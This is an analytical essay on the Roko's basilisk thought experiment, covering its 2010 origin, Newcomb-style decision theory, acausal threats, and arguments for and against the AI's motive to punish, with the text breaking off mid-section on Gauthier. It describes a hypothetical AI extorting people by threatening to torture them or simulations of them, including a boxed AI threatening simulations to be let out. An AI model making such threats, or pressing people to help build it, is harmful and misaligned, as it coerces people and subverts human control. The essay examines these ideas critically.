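# Why the Roko's Basilisk Argument Fails: Timing, Simulated Copies and the Motive to Punish

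## What Roko argued and the ideas the argument uses

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum for discussing rationality, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI. The argument is that if people can foresee that such an AI would punish those who did not help, they have a reason to help build it now, and that if they would respond in that way, the AI gains by being the kind that punishes. In this report, "the basilisk" means the hypothetical AI, and "the basilisk argument" means the reasoning that its punishments give people a reason to help.

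The name "Roko's basilisk" came after the post. In legend, a basilisk is a reptile that kills with a glance, and David Langford's 1988 science fiction story "BLIT" features images that destroy the mind of anyone who looks at them. A commenter on Roko's post saw a likeness between these and the argument, since by Roko's reasoning just reading the post put a person at risk. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, another user coined the full phrase in early 2011.

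According to LessWrong's wiki article on the affair, most of the forum members who replied to Roko rejected his argument, and scepticism there seems to have grown since. Their reasons are not all compatible, though. Someone who thinks the AI would gain nothing by punishing people disagrees with someone who thinks it might gain something, but that no human knows enough about the AI to be a target.

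### The post of 23 July 2010

Roko's post was titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". It followed a post from the day before about people who want to give everything they can to reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or equally permanent ruin) and strain their relationships by doing so. The relevant charity was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Roko was an intern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, had proposed in 2004 that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. He called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, and people around the institute were still discussing it as a plan in 2010.

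Roko supposed that the plan succeeds and that a "positive singularity", an explosion of machine intelligence that turns out well, leaves a single superintelligent system in charge, carrying out CEV. That AI would have wanted to arrive sooner because, as RationalWiki explains, more than 150,000 people die every day and the AI could have saved many of them. Roko suggested that it might therefore have precommitted to punish "all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than their whole disposable income to the cause. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an act that one may have no reason to perform when the time comes. The prospect of punishment would bring in more money, which would raise the chance of a good outcome.

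Many retellings leave out Roko's strange choice of targets. The AI would punish people who had worked on the problem, rather than its enemies or the indifferent public. The future would be "a living hell" for perhaps the least generous half of those people, while anyone who had ignored the problem would enjoy a world of "fun and plenty". Thinking about the threat put a person at greater risk, because an incentive only works on someone who considers it. Roko granted that this would be unjust, but called it the kind of injustice that is "oh-so-very utilitarian".

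Roko offered the trick in the title as a way to escape the threat, which does not itself depend on the trick. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. A donor could therefore buy a lottery ticket, firmly resolved to give away any winnings, and in some branch a version of that donor would win and donate the money. Roko hoped this would count as keeping the donor's side of the bargain. When someone asked in the comments whether he was really doing it, he answered "sure".

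Roko wrote in the comments that the AI's design should move from CEV to "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". He warned that if we build an AI that pursues humanity's extrapolated wishes as a utilitarian would, it will torture some of its own supporters, so we should not build it. The better-known argument starts from the same conditional but draws the opposite conclusion, that the AI is coming and people had better pay, and it is a mistake to read Roko's post as that kind of appeal for money.

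It is less clear who was supposed to suffer. The passages that LessWrong and RationalWiki quote mention only people: donors, and "current existential risk reducers" who find themselves in the world after the singularity. Read plainly, that is a threat to those who live long enough to see the AI arrive. In RationalWiki's summary, however, the AI simulates the donors, first to predict their behaviour and then to punish the simulations for it. A simulated copy is a computer-run mind built to match a particular person's memories, character and reasoning. None of the quoted passages mentions one. The idea was already circulating on the forum, where Stuart Armstrong had posted in February 2010 about an AI that threatens simulated people, so readers could easily have connected it to Roko's threat. A threat to the living needs no theory of personal identity, but it excludes anyone who dies before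 the AI exists. Punishing copies would extend the threat to the dead only if the AI can rebuild them and the rebuilt person is the one who failed to give.

### How the argument changed in the retelling

Yudkowsky answered angrily, in a comment that Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* dates to 24 July 2010. Within hours he had deleted the post and its discussion, and he banned the topic from the forum until October 2015. He later said he had never thought Roko's scenario was correct. But Roko had reported that one person at the institute was having nightmares about it, and Yudkowsky feared that somebody might find a variant that worked. The ban backfired. Outsiders inferred that the forum's members believed the argument, and they could no longer read the deleted comments, many of which refuted it. For several years the main source was RationalWiki. According to LessWrong, RationalWiki's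 editors at first thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's programme. RationalWiki's article still likens the basilisk to a reason for giving money, though it also notes that Roko wanted to expose a flaw in CEV.

Current versions differ from Roko's post in ways that affect whether the argument works. Some threaten a larger group of people. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* (March 2025) quotes Roko's sentence about donors, then extends the danger to anyone who knew about the future AI and failed to help it. The copy has also become more central. In a passage from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, reproduced in West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), the basilisk's only offer is not to torture a perfect copy of your mind if you work to bring the basilisk into existence quickly.

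The AI's character has also changed. *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, a later defence of the idea, distinguishes Roko's roughly benevolent AI from a refined version that drops CEV and gives the AI a simple goal tied to its own existence. Critics can't argue that this AI would have scruples about torture. But Roko could point to people who were planning to build the benevolent AI, while a defender of the refined version has to explain why anybody would build a machine whose main goal is to have been built. The usual answer is that people will build it because they fear it, but this already assumes that the threat works.

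### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy

All these versions have the same timing problem: by the time the basilisk can punish anyone, that person has already helped or not helped. Roko addressed this problem using ideas from decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. Two standard problems show where these ideas come from.

In Newcomb's problem, you face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. You must decide whether to take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before you choose, a predictor with an excellent record has put the $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

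Causal decision theory is the view that you should choose the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. The contents of the opaque box are fixed in this sense, because your choice cannot change them. Let *q* be your probability that the million is already there. Taking only the opaque box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

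Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, counting what the act indicates as well as what it causes. Taking only the opaque box is excellent news about its contents. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, the two options are worth:

- one box: *p* × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy, *p*, is above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss.

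Logical decision theories also recommend taking one box, but for a different reason. Their adherents treat a choice as the output of a procedure that may also be run or modelled elsewhere, in this case inside the predictor. If your way of deciding yields "one box", then an accurate model of it also yielded "one box", and the predictor put the million in the box. These theories include Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, and the later functional decision theory. Roko was drawing on unfinished work, because Yudkowsky's long paper on the timeless theory deferred the formal statement of the algorithm.

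The prisoner's dilemma brings in a second chooser. Two players each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other does. LessWrong's wiki article gives these payoffs, with yours first:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $10, $10 | $0, $15 |
| You defect | $15, $0 | $1, $1 |

The other player could also be an exact copy of you, facing the same choice in the same state of mind. A causal decision theorist reasons that their own move doesn't cause the copy's. If the copy cooperates, defecting pays $15 instead of $10, and if it defects, defecting pays $1 instead of nothing. So both players defect, and each gets $1. An evidential decision theorist treats cooperating as conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates too, which leaves a choice between $10 and $1. A logical decision theorist says that the two moves are outputs of one procedure, and picks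 the output that is better when both players produce it. Evidential and logical decision theorists therefore cooperate with their copies, and each player gets $10.

This result depends on how alike the players are. If the other player matches your move with probability *r*, an evidential decision theorist expects 10*r* dollars from cooperating and 15 − 14*r* from defecting, so she cooperates only if *r* is above 0.625. If the other player is a stranger who tosses a coin, *r* is one half and she defects. A logical decision theorist is stricter, because two players' moves may match for reasons unrelated to how either of them decides.

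Evidential and logical decision theorists have agreed so far, but they disagree about a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor puts in the million only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. If you see the million, evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because taking the extra $1,000 is no longer evidence that the million is missing. An accurate predictor will have foreseen this, so people who reason this way seldom see the million. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its own situation, even when doing so now leaves it worse off. It therefore leaves the $1,000, because that was the best policy.

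| | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | Take both | Take one | Take one |
| Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem, both boxes transparent | Take both | Take both | Take one |

The last row is the most relevant to the basilisk. Once the AI exists, it is like the person looking at the full box: it already knows who helped, and punishing those who didn't will neither change that nor be evidence of a better outcome. If it still spends resources on punishment, it must be following a policy whose benefit came from people expecting it. An AI that does not exist yet cannot bind itself, so Roko's word "precommitted" makes most sense as a description of an updateless agent, which acts as it would have bound itself to act if it had existed earlier.

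### Acausal trade and acausal threats

The players in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy can be in different places, or even different centuries. Caspar Oesterheld argues that if the universe is big enough, it probably contains distant civilisations whose members reason much as we do, and that by giving weight to their values we make it more likely that they give weight to ours. This is acausal trade, in which each side does something for the other because of what it can work out about the other, without any contact or causal influence between them.

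An acausal threat has the same structure, with a harm in place of the benefit. The parties cannot communicate or affect each other, so the threat works only through each one's reasoning about the other. RationalWiki quotes a deliberately silly example by the commenter Mitchell Porter. Egbert, an unfriendly AI, will torture puppies unless Tom Carmody of New York buys the complete works of the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley. The two never meet, but Egbert has chosen to simulate a possible person just like Tom, and Tom happens to have daydreamed about an AI just like Egbert. Tom takes the daydream seriously and buys the books.

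This silly example shows how many conditions must hold. Tom's daydream must match a real Egbert, down to the obsession with Sheckley, and Egbert's simulation must match a real Tom. Tom must also be someone who would give in, and Egbert must be able to tell. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players have this knowledge because they are assumed to be exact copies of each other. LessWrong's wiki article stipulates it for Roko's case by assuming that the earlier agent knows the later one's source code.

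Trades and threats also differ in what the parties want. Both sides of a trade are glad that the other thought of them. The target of a threat would rather the threatener had never thought of making it, and the threatener would rather not carry it out, since doing so uses resources and gains nothing. An agent can be good at acausal trade without being easy to threaten.

### The argument in six premises

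With these ideas in place, the basilisk argument in its strongest form goes as follows.

1. The basilisk will exist, or is likely enough to exist that a sensible person should take it into account.
2. It will be able to identify you, either because you are still alive or because it can rebuild you from what you left behind.
3. Its policy towards people who did not help can matter to your choice now, although nothing it does can cause that choice.
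4. Punishing pays. By its own goals, an AI with a policy of punishing does better than one without, even after the cost of carrying the punishments out.
5. The punishment concerns you. Whoever suffers it is you, or is someone whose suffering you have the same reason to avoid as your own.
6. Obeying lowers your risk, once you have counted everything else that might happen to you for obeying.

Therefore you have a reason to help create the basilisk.

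The argument for "help now" needs all six premises. RationalWiki's editors break the assumptions down further and point out that each added condition makes the whole less probable, even if it makes the story more gripping. As an illustration, someone who gave each premise even odds, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all six together a probability of 1 in 64. A defender can answer that a small probability is enough if the punishment is terrible, which is why the argument is compared to Pascal's wager. The premises also depend on one another. The fourth has no support without the third, because the AI gains nothing from a policy that cannot affect anyone's choice.

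Roko's own conclusion depends on fewer premises. He only had to show what the AI would do if people built it to the CEV design, not that it will exist. He also didn't need the fifth or sixth premise, because an AI that tortures simulated copies of its supporters would be a terrible thing to build whether or not the copies are the original people, and whether or not a donation would have spared them. An objection to either premise can therefore show a worried reader that they have no reason to obey, without refuting Roko's case against CEV. To refute that case, a critic has to show that an AI acting on humanity's considered wishes would not carry out the punishment.

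## The case that the threat works

A defender of the basilisk argument first has to explain how an AI that does not exist yet can give anyone a reason to act. LessWrong's wiki article sets out Roko's answer with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice is making a decision now. Bob is a program that will run only after she has decided, and she knows his exact source code.

### Alice and Bob

Bob is programmed to do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice can read this rule, so she can predict what he will do in either case. If she is certain that Bob will exist oneday, she is choosing between less money with a friendly Bob and more money with a hostile one. If the hostile Bob is bad enough, she pays. The rule affects her choice because she knows what it is, so Bob doesn't need to send anything back in time.

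It is harder to see why Bob would stick to the rule if she refused. If he follows causal decision theory, he leaves Alice alone, because by the time he runs she has either paid or not, and hurting her would use up resources without bringing any in. Alice can read that in the code too, so the threat fails and she keeps her money.

Now suppose Bob follows a logical decision theory. He recognises that when Alice predicted what he would do, she was in effect running his decision procedure in her head, so she had already reached his conclusion about punishing refusal before she chose whether to pay. If he would let a refusal go, she foresaw that and kept the money, but if he would punish it, she foresaw that and had a reason to pay. Bob therefore treats his conclusion and her prediction as one decision, as the players do in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, and chooses to punish refusal because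 that gets him paid. Alice corresponds to the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and Bob to the person choosing between the boxes.

Bob can gain from the threat even if it rarely works. As an illustration, suppose that Alice's money is worth 100 units to him, that he would lose 1 unit by punishing her, and that she would keep the money if he made no threat. If the threat makes her pay with probability *p*, his policy is worth 100*p* − (1 − *p*) on average. That is positive whenever *p* is above 1/101, so Bob gains even if only one Alice in a hundred gives in. If every Alice gives in, he never has to punish anyone.

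Bob still has to be willing to punish the Alices who refuse. A defender can support this with a puzzle from Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). God tosses a fair coin. On tails, God would have given you $1 million if you are the sort of person who would pay $5 on heads. The coin comes up heads, and God asks for the $5. Most people are not tempted to pay, since tails didn't happen. But Alexander points out that if you were designing an AI, you would probably want it to pay. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $499,997.50 on average. For a defender, punishing a refuser is like paying the $5. Bob loses something by punishing an Alice who refuses, but he follows the policy because it gains him much more from the Alices who comply.

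In Roko's argument, Bob stands for the benevolent AI, and Alice's money stands for whatever donors can do to make that AI arrive sooner. Since more people die the later it arrives, an AI that only weighed total harm against total benefit could accept a great deal of suffering among a few donors. Roko thought the AI would single out people who had considered the argument, because they had a better chance of simulating its source code in their heads.

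Yudkowsky rejects the argument, but he also gives its defenders some help. In 2014 he wrote that the most blatant obstacle to it was the AI's lack of any incentive to follow through. But he added that most reasons for thinking rational players can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma also count against that obstacle. Someone who cooperates with a copy of themselves because the two choices are linked can't dismiss the threat merely by pointing out that the AI acts too late.

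Critics can still reject the third premise by denying that the link exists between a human and a future AI. Or they can accept that premise and reject the fourth, arguing that an AI would gain nothing by using the link for threats.

### The refined version and its self-confirming answer

The LessWrong post *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans* defends the refined version of the argument, in which the AI need not be benevolent. The user Horosphere wrote it a few months after asking the forum for a convincing reason not to worry about acausal threats. Horosphere didn't find any of the answers convincing, but hopes to be proved wrong.

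In the refined version, the AI can have almost any goal, as long as its existence helps achieve that goal. An AI that wants to cover the universe in paperclips, for example, gets more paperclips if somebody builds it. Horosphere therefore doesn't think that anyone has to build a basilisk on purpose. People might build a superintelligence for some other reason, and it would then work out that a policy of punishment helps AIs like itself to exist. This challenges the objection that nobody would want to build such a machine. The AI would search for people to punish in several ways, including scanning the internet for those who had considered the threat and defied it, and simulating typical human minds thinking the same thoughts.

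Whether a future superintelligence would carry out the threat depends on whether it would benefit from torturing people in proportion to how far they chose not to help create it. To answer that, the AI has to work out how people will respond, and people have to work out what the AI will do.

Whether the AI will punish has two possible answers, and either one is self-confirming if both sides arrive at it. If both arrive at "yes", people who expect punishment will help, and their help makes the AI more likely to exist, so punishing serves its purpose. If both arrive at "no", nobody helps out of fear, and punishing would achieve nothing. Horosphere concedes that the second outcome is possible, so the defender needs some reason to expect the first.

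Horosphere's reason is that many people are already afraid. They have read the counterarguments, don't want the basilisk to exist and don't enjoy believing that it might, but they remain disturbed. Some of them seem likely to act on the fear. With the invented numbers above, Bob gained even if only one person in a hundred gave in, so a defender doesn't have to show that most people would. Horosphere adds that the argument is too general for people to escape it by saying they are unlike those who are afraid.

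The familiar form of the basilisk may also be a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. There are endless possible AIs and demands, but far more people have thought about the AI that wants help coming into existence than about any other. If a future AI tries to work out which threat its potential creators had in mind, the familiar basilisk is the obvious candidate.

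If everyone refused, the AI would have nothing to gain from threatening them. But Horosphere compares the people considering the threat to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where refusing while others give in could be so terrible that even someone who normally cooperates would give in too. A critic can dispute the fourth premise by arguing that refusal is the better policy and that the AI gains nothing by threatening people who refuse.

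### Punishing in only some worlds

Running simulations takes computing power that the AI could use for something else. Horosphere suggests that the AI could save most of that power by punishing people only at random. The AI could arise in many possible versions of history, and its policy covers all of them, so it could decide in advance to punish people only in worlds with some rare, randomly distributed property.

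Alice doesn't know which kind of world she is in, so the threat still gives her some reason to pay. Suppose that the punishment would be a million times as bad for her as paying, and that she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI will exist. If the AI punished refusers in every world, her expected loss from refusing would be 10,000 times her loss from paying. The AI could therefore punish in only slightly more than one world in 10,000 and still leave her better off paying, which would cut the resources it expects to use on punishment by a factor of nearly 10,000. With a worse punishment, it could punish even less often.

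Randomising reduces how much punishment the AI must carry out, but not to zero. The AI still needs a reason to punish anyone in the worlds where the random draw selects punishment, and that reason has to come from the policy's effect on people deciding now.

### Why a crude model might be enough

Alice has Bob's source code, but no human has the source code of a superintelligence. Horosphere replies that Alice doesn't need most of the code, because nearly everything in the AI's mind is irrelevant to whether it punishes people. The relevant part is an argument short enough for a human to follow. Similarly, nobody can predict each move of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually give up a pawn before a queen.

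Andrew Critch's essay *acausal normalcy* offers the defender some technical support, although Critch is discussing how two agents can reach an agreement. If each agent tries to simulate the other, it has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end. Critch argues that the agents do better to write out arguments or formal proofs about each other. With tools modelled on Löb's theorem, such an argument can validate itself without the regress. Roughly, the theorem is that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can prove the statement. A defender can infer that knowing the right argument about an agent may substitute for a full simulation.

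Perhaps the AI could run through the argument in a sealed-off part of its mind, so that humans who thought about it would expect punishment, and then ignore the conclusion. Horosphere thinks this might work if evidential decision theory is right, because the sealed-off reasoning would still be evidence of what humans had thought. On a logical decision theory, the same reasoning determines both what the human should expect and what the AI should do, so if the AI can soundly reject the conclusion, the human who accepted it made a mistake.

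Objections about knowledge apply to the third premise, because the AI has no reason to carry out a threat that a person can't tell from a bluff.

### Why the usual dismissals leave the defender unconvinced

Horosphere finds that none of the differing objections from LessWrong's users settles the matter alone, and would be satisfied with a very powerful counterargument, even if it fell short of proof. The user Raemon reports in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) that about once a month somebody new comes to the forum with this worry. In the past, other users would explain why there was no need to worry, and the newcomer would often reply with an edge case that the explanation hadn't covered.

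Horosphere thinks the basilisk differs from a stranger who promises you a fantastic reward for your wallet, a comparison often used to dismiss it. You have no more reason to expect the stranger's reward than a fantastic punishment for handing the wallet over, so the two possibilities cancel out. With the basilisk, they don't, in Horosphere's view. Many people expect someone to build a superintelligence on this planet, perhaps within decades, and an AI is much more likely to want to exist than to want not to. Horosphere estimates that the chance that responding to the basilisk would make a significant difference is almost certainly above one in a thousand, while another user put it nearer one in ten billion.

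Other users object that rival AIs could make opposite demands, so that helping one might bring punishment from another. Horosphere answers that AIs clever enough to make acausal threats should also be clever enough to cooperate, and might agree to threaten humans together. They might even have norms against extortion that protect only minds like their own, much as people object to torture but don't extend that protection to animals. Rival demands bear on the sixth premise, that obeying lowers your risk, and norms against extortion bear on the fourth.

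Yudkowsky has said there are further obstacles to the basilisk, which he won't describe in case somebody finds a way around them. A worried reader therefore can't check them, and Horosphere wonders whether Yudkowsky said this partly to reassure people.

Some people advise precommitting never to give in, so that no AI has any reason to threaten you. Horosphere fears that this works only for people who precommitted before they understood the threat. Horosphere at first dismissed the basilisk for causal reasons, with some unease, and came to see sense in it only after learning about functional decision theory. By then, the AI's model of such a person would show someone who understood the threat and had not yet ruled out obeying it. A later vow to refuse, or to stop thinking about the subject, might look to the AI like an attempt to escape a threat that had already worked. Horosphere describes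 a "logical event horizon", past which trying to return to ignorance only makes things worse, and concludes that a rational person past that point would try to speed up AI progress.

This worry assumes that the AI's policy depends on what a person was once tempted to do. Critics who favour refusal reply that it depends instead on whether the threat gets the person to help, and someone who refuses today does not help the AI.

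### Three versions of the threat

Defenders sometimes differ on whom the AI would punish. In Horosphere's account, it could punish the people themselves, copies of them, or beings similar to them. An objection that rules out one of these punishments may leave another possible, so it helps to consider the three separately.

| Version | Who suffers | What the AI must be able to do | What you must believe to fear for yourself |
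|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment of survivors | People still alive when the AI arrives | Find them and learn what they did | You may live that long |
| Punishment of later copies | Simulated copies that the AI makes after it arrives | Rebuild a mind from the traces a person left | The copy is you, or its suffering should matter to you as your own does |
| You may already be a copy | Copies living through what seems to be the present | Run copies that can't tell they are copies | You may be one of them |

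The surviving passages of Roko's post fit the survivor version. Tom Chivers's account, which West Coast Stat Views quotes, describes copies made later. Chivers says a perfect copy of your mind "would essentially be you", so making one would amount to bringing you back to life. The fifth premise, that the punishment concerns you, depends on whether such a copy would be you.

A comment under Rob Bensinger's 2015 post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* shows how the third version works. An AI that its makers have shut in a box tells a human that it will create and torture billions of simulations of that person unless the human lets it out, and that the human might be one of those simulations. The threat to the copies becomes a threat to the listener through self-locating uncertainty, which means not knowing which of several observers with the same experiences one is. Horosphere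 argues that the copies don't have to be exact, as long as they can't tell that they are simulations.

The timing is also different for a copy. An original person who refuses to help does so before the AI exists, but a copy refuses while the AI is running it, and the punishment follows by ordinary cause and effect. Even a causal decision theorist would have a reason to care what the AI does next if she thought she might be such a copy.

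## The case that the AI would have no reason to punish

The most common objection to the basilisk is that, like Bob when he follows causal decision theory, it would gain nothing by punishing people after they had decided whether to help build it. This applies to both survivors and simulated copies. The objection is to the fourth premise, that the AI benefits from punishing people, and it doesn't depend on the AI being kind. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would also have no reason to torture anyone, because torture wouldn't produce paperclips.

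The objection does assume that the AI weighs only what its acts can cause, unlike the Bob who follows a logical decision theory.

### The AI's choice once it exists

With Alice and Bob, a person's help was worth 100 units to the AI and punishing that person cost it 1. When the AI comes to decide, the person has already helped or not, and these are its possible totals:

| | The person helped | The person did not help |
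|---|---|---|
| The AI punishes | 99 | −1 |
| The AI does not punish | 100 | 0 |

In both columns, the AI is 1 unit better off if it doesn't punish. In game theory terms, not punishing dominates punishing. Nobody expects the basilisk to punish people who helped, but the left-hand column is included to show that the AI loses the same amount by punishing whatever the person chose.

The size of the 100 doesn't matter either. However much an AI would have valued existing a century sooner, torturing somebody now can't make it have existed any earlier.

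A person deciding whether to help can work this out in advance. Suppose that helping would cost her 10 units and that the punishment would cost her 1,000. She moves first and the AI moves second, so there are three ways things can go:

| | Her payoff | The AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | −10 | 100 |
| She refuses and the AI lets it go | 0 | 0 |
| She refuses and the AI punishes her | −1,000 | −1 |

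Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, starting with the last move. If she refuses, the AI gets 0 if it does nothing and −1 if it punishes her, so it does nothing. She can foresee that, so she expects to lose 10 if she complies and nothing if she refuses, and she refuses.

The outcome the defender wants is also stable. Suppose a person plans to help, and the AI plans to punish refusal. She would do worse by refusing, because the AI would then punish her. The AI would gain nothing by dropping its plan, because it never has to carry out the punishment if she helps. Neither can do better by changing plans alone, so this pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. It matches Horosphere's self-confirming "yes".

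In 1965, as Econlib recounts, the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter standard, called subgame perfection, that rules out equilibria like this. It requires a plan to be the best available at every point the game could reach, including points the players never expect to reach. The AI's plan fails just after a refusal, where it would have to choose −1 over 0. Game theorists call such a threat non-credible. Credibility is also basic to military strategy, and Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, builds his account of the use of force on credible threats and promises.

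People who make threats can get around the problem. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, credits the strategist Thomas Schelling with observing that someone trying to deter an opponent may do better by being irrational, having fewer options or knowing less. A general who burns the bridge behind his army can't retreat, so the enemy has to expect a fight. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, uses the example of nuisance suits, meritless lawsuits that people bring in the hope of a settlement. The defendant can ignore the suit if going to trial would cost the plaintiff more than the plaintiff could win. But a plaintiff who has already paid the lawyer has less to lose by continuing.

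Committing to a threat works because the threatener does it before the target decides, and because the target finds out. The basilisk can't commit itself to punishing anyone before it exists.

### The ordinary reasons for punishing after the fact

Courts can be rational in punishing people for things that nobody can undo, so anyone who argues that the AI would have no reason to punish needs to explain why the courts' reasons don't apply to it. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* considers deterrence, rehabilitation and enforcing cooperation, and says that none of them seems to apply, which leaves only revenge. That is mostly right, but whether some of these reasons apply depends on the AI's circumstances.

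A court that jails a burglar discourages other burglars. Once the basilisk exists, though, nobody else can commit the offence of failing to help create it, so there is nobody to discourage. If it wanted people to obey it from then on, it could achieve that more directly by punishing those who disobey its current orders and publicising the punishments.

Reputation is a more promising reason to punish, and Selten invented the standard puzzle about it. A chain has a shop in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival does, the chain either starts a price war or shares the market. A price war costs the chain more than sharing, but it seems sensible to fight the early rivals to scare off the later ones.

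Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* works through the puzzle backwards. In the last town the chain has nobody left to scare, so it shares the market. Everyone knows this, so a fierce reputation would gain the chain nothing there, and it has no reason to fight in the town before. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so the chain never fights.

In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) described a "disturbing disagreement" between the theory behind this result and how people would plausibly play. In 1982 the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that fighting early rivals can be rational if later ones are unsure what kind of firm they face. A defender of the basilisk can fairly say that a reputation for ferocity is sometimes worth the losses needed to build it.

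Even so, the chain fights only to deter competitors in the towns that are left. By the time the basilisk exists, everyone who could have helped create it has already decided whether to do so. Like the chain after the twentieth town, it has no one left to deter.

It is hard to see why the AI would punish these people to impress somebody else, such as a rival superintelligence or a successor it wants to control, even if a display of ferocity could be useful. An agent earns a reputation for keeping threats by announcing them and then carrying them out, and the AI never announced anything to these people. A rival that watched it torture them over an old grievance might decide that the AI was too dangerous to bargain with.

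Prisons also keep dangerous people away from potential victims. An AI with living enemies could have a similar reason to disarm them, and it might be ruthless about it. But that reason would apply to anyone who could hurt the AI, including people who once gave it money, and only for as long as they could hurt it. It would give the AI no reason to torture anyone or to rebuild a dead person, who could be a danger only after being rebuilt.

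That leaves retribution, the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if nobody benefits. If the AI valued retribution for its own sake, punishing would achieve something it valued, and the first table would be wrong. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes a view on which a genuinely rational agent can't have senseless revenge as an end. Relying on that view here would be unwise, because the AI can have almost any goal in the refined version of the argument.

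A better reply is that it would be odd for a believer in retribution to single out people for failing to donate. Roko himself called the punishment unjust. The novelist Charles Stross, whom RationalWiki cites, points out that if the AI develops by repeatedly improving an early "seed" program, people alive today will have contributed to it only very indirectly. He compares blaming them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee her descendants' actions.

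In the LessWrong discussion *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, one user argues that no rational agent carries out a threat unless doing so causes it some benefit. The original poster replies that the AI might suspect that it is in a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation will punish it for not punishing us. That would give it an ordinary causal reason to punish us. But the simulators could just as well be testing whether it tortures people, as RationalWiki suggests, and might punish it if it does. Without evidence about what they want, the AI's fear of them gives it no reason to choose torture over mercy.

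### Failed threats and nuclear war

Philosophers faced the same problem during the Cold War. A country threatens to destroy its enemy's cities if the enemy attacks. If the enemy attacks anyway, the threat has failed, and retaliating would kill millions of people without saving anyone. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny argued that a country that had suffered a nuclear attack would have no reason to strike back, not even a self-interested one. Yet many people believed that the threat was keeping the peace. If it can be rational to carry out such a threat after it has failed, the objection to the basilisk is weaker.

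Kavka imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It expects the enemy to see through a bluff, so it has to mean the threat, but it knows that retaliating would be wrong. Kavka argues that this nation would be right to intend to retaliate, although it would be wrong to act on that intention. Intentions can have what he calls "autonomous effects", because other people respond to them whether or not anybody carries them out.

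But the nation can't simply decide to have the intention. To intend something rationally, you have to think you would have good enough reason to do it, and the nation knows that it wouldn't. Kavka concludes that it might have to corrupt itself deliberately, by changing its own values until it is willing to retaliate. Otherwise it could give control to someone vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically.

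Kavka's argument doesn't support the basilisk argument. The nation's intention to retaliate benefits it before any attack, while the enemy is still deciding whether to strike. An AI that forms an intention to punish after everyone has decided whether to help build it can't deter anybody. Kavka also never argues that the retaliation itself would be justified.

The philosopher David Gauthier defended retaliation in a 1984 paper. As MacIntosh (1991) summarises the argument in *Retaliation Rationalized*, if it is in your interest to intend an act, the intention is rational, and if the intention is rational, so is the act, even when the act leaves you worse off. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains*, rejected the last step. He judged the intention and the act separately, so it could be rational to make yourself willing to retaliate and still irrational to retaliate.

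If Gauthier was right in 1984, the payoff table doesn't settle what the AI should do, because it lists only what the AI gains at the time of acting. His early view is the closest this literature comes to the defender's claim that Bob should punish Alice, but he later changed his mind.

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) begins with a farmer who wants his neighbour's help with his harvest and promises to help with hers a week later. He will then retire to Florida, so once she has helped him, he has nothing to gain by keeping his promise. Gauthier thinks he should keep it anyway. She wouldn't have helped him if he weren't the kind of person who would keep it, and he is better off exchanging help than he would have been harvesting alone.

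Gauthier says the same about Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will pay you $1 million at midnight if you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning, which would make you ill for a day. You will have the money before it is time to drink. Gauthier would drink the toxin, because getting a million dollars and a day's illness is better than getting neither.

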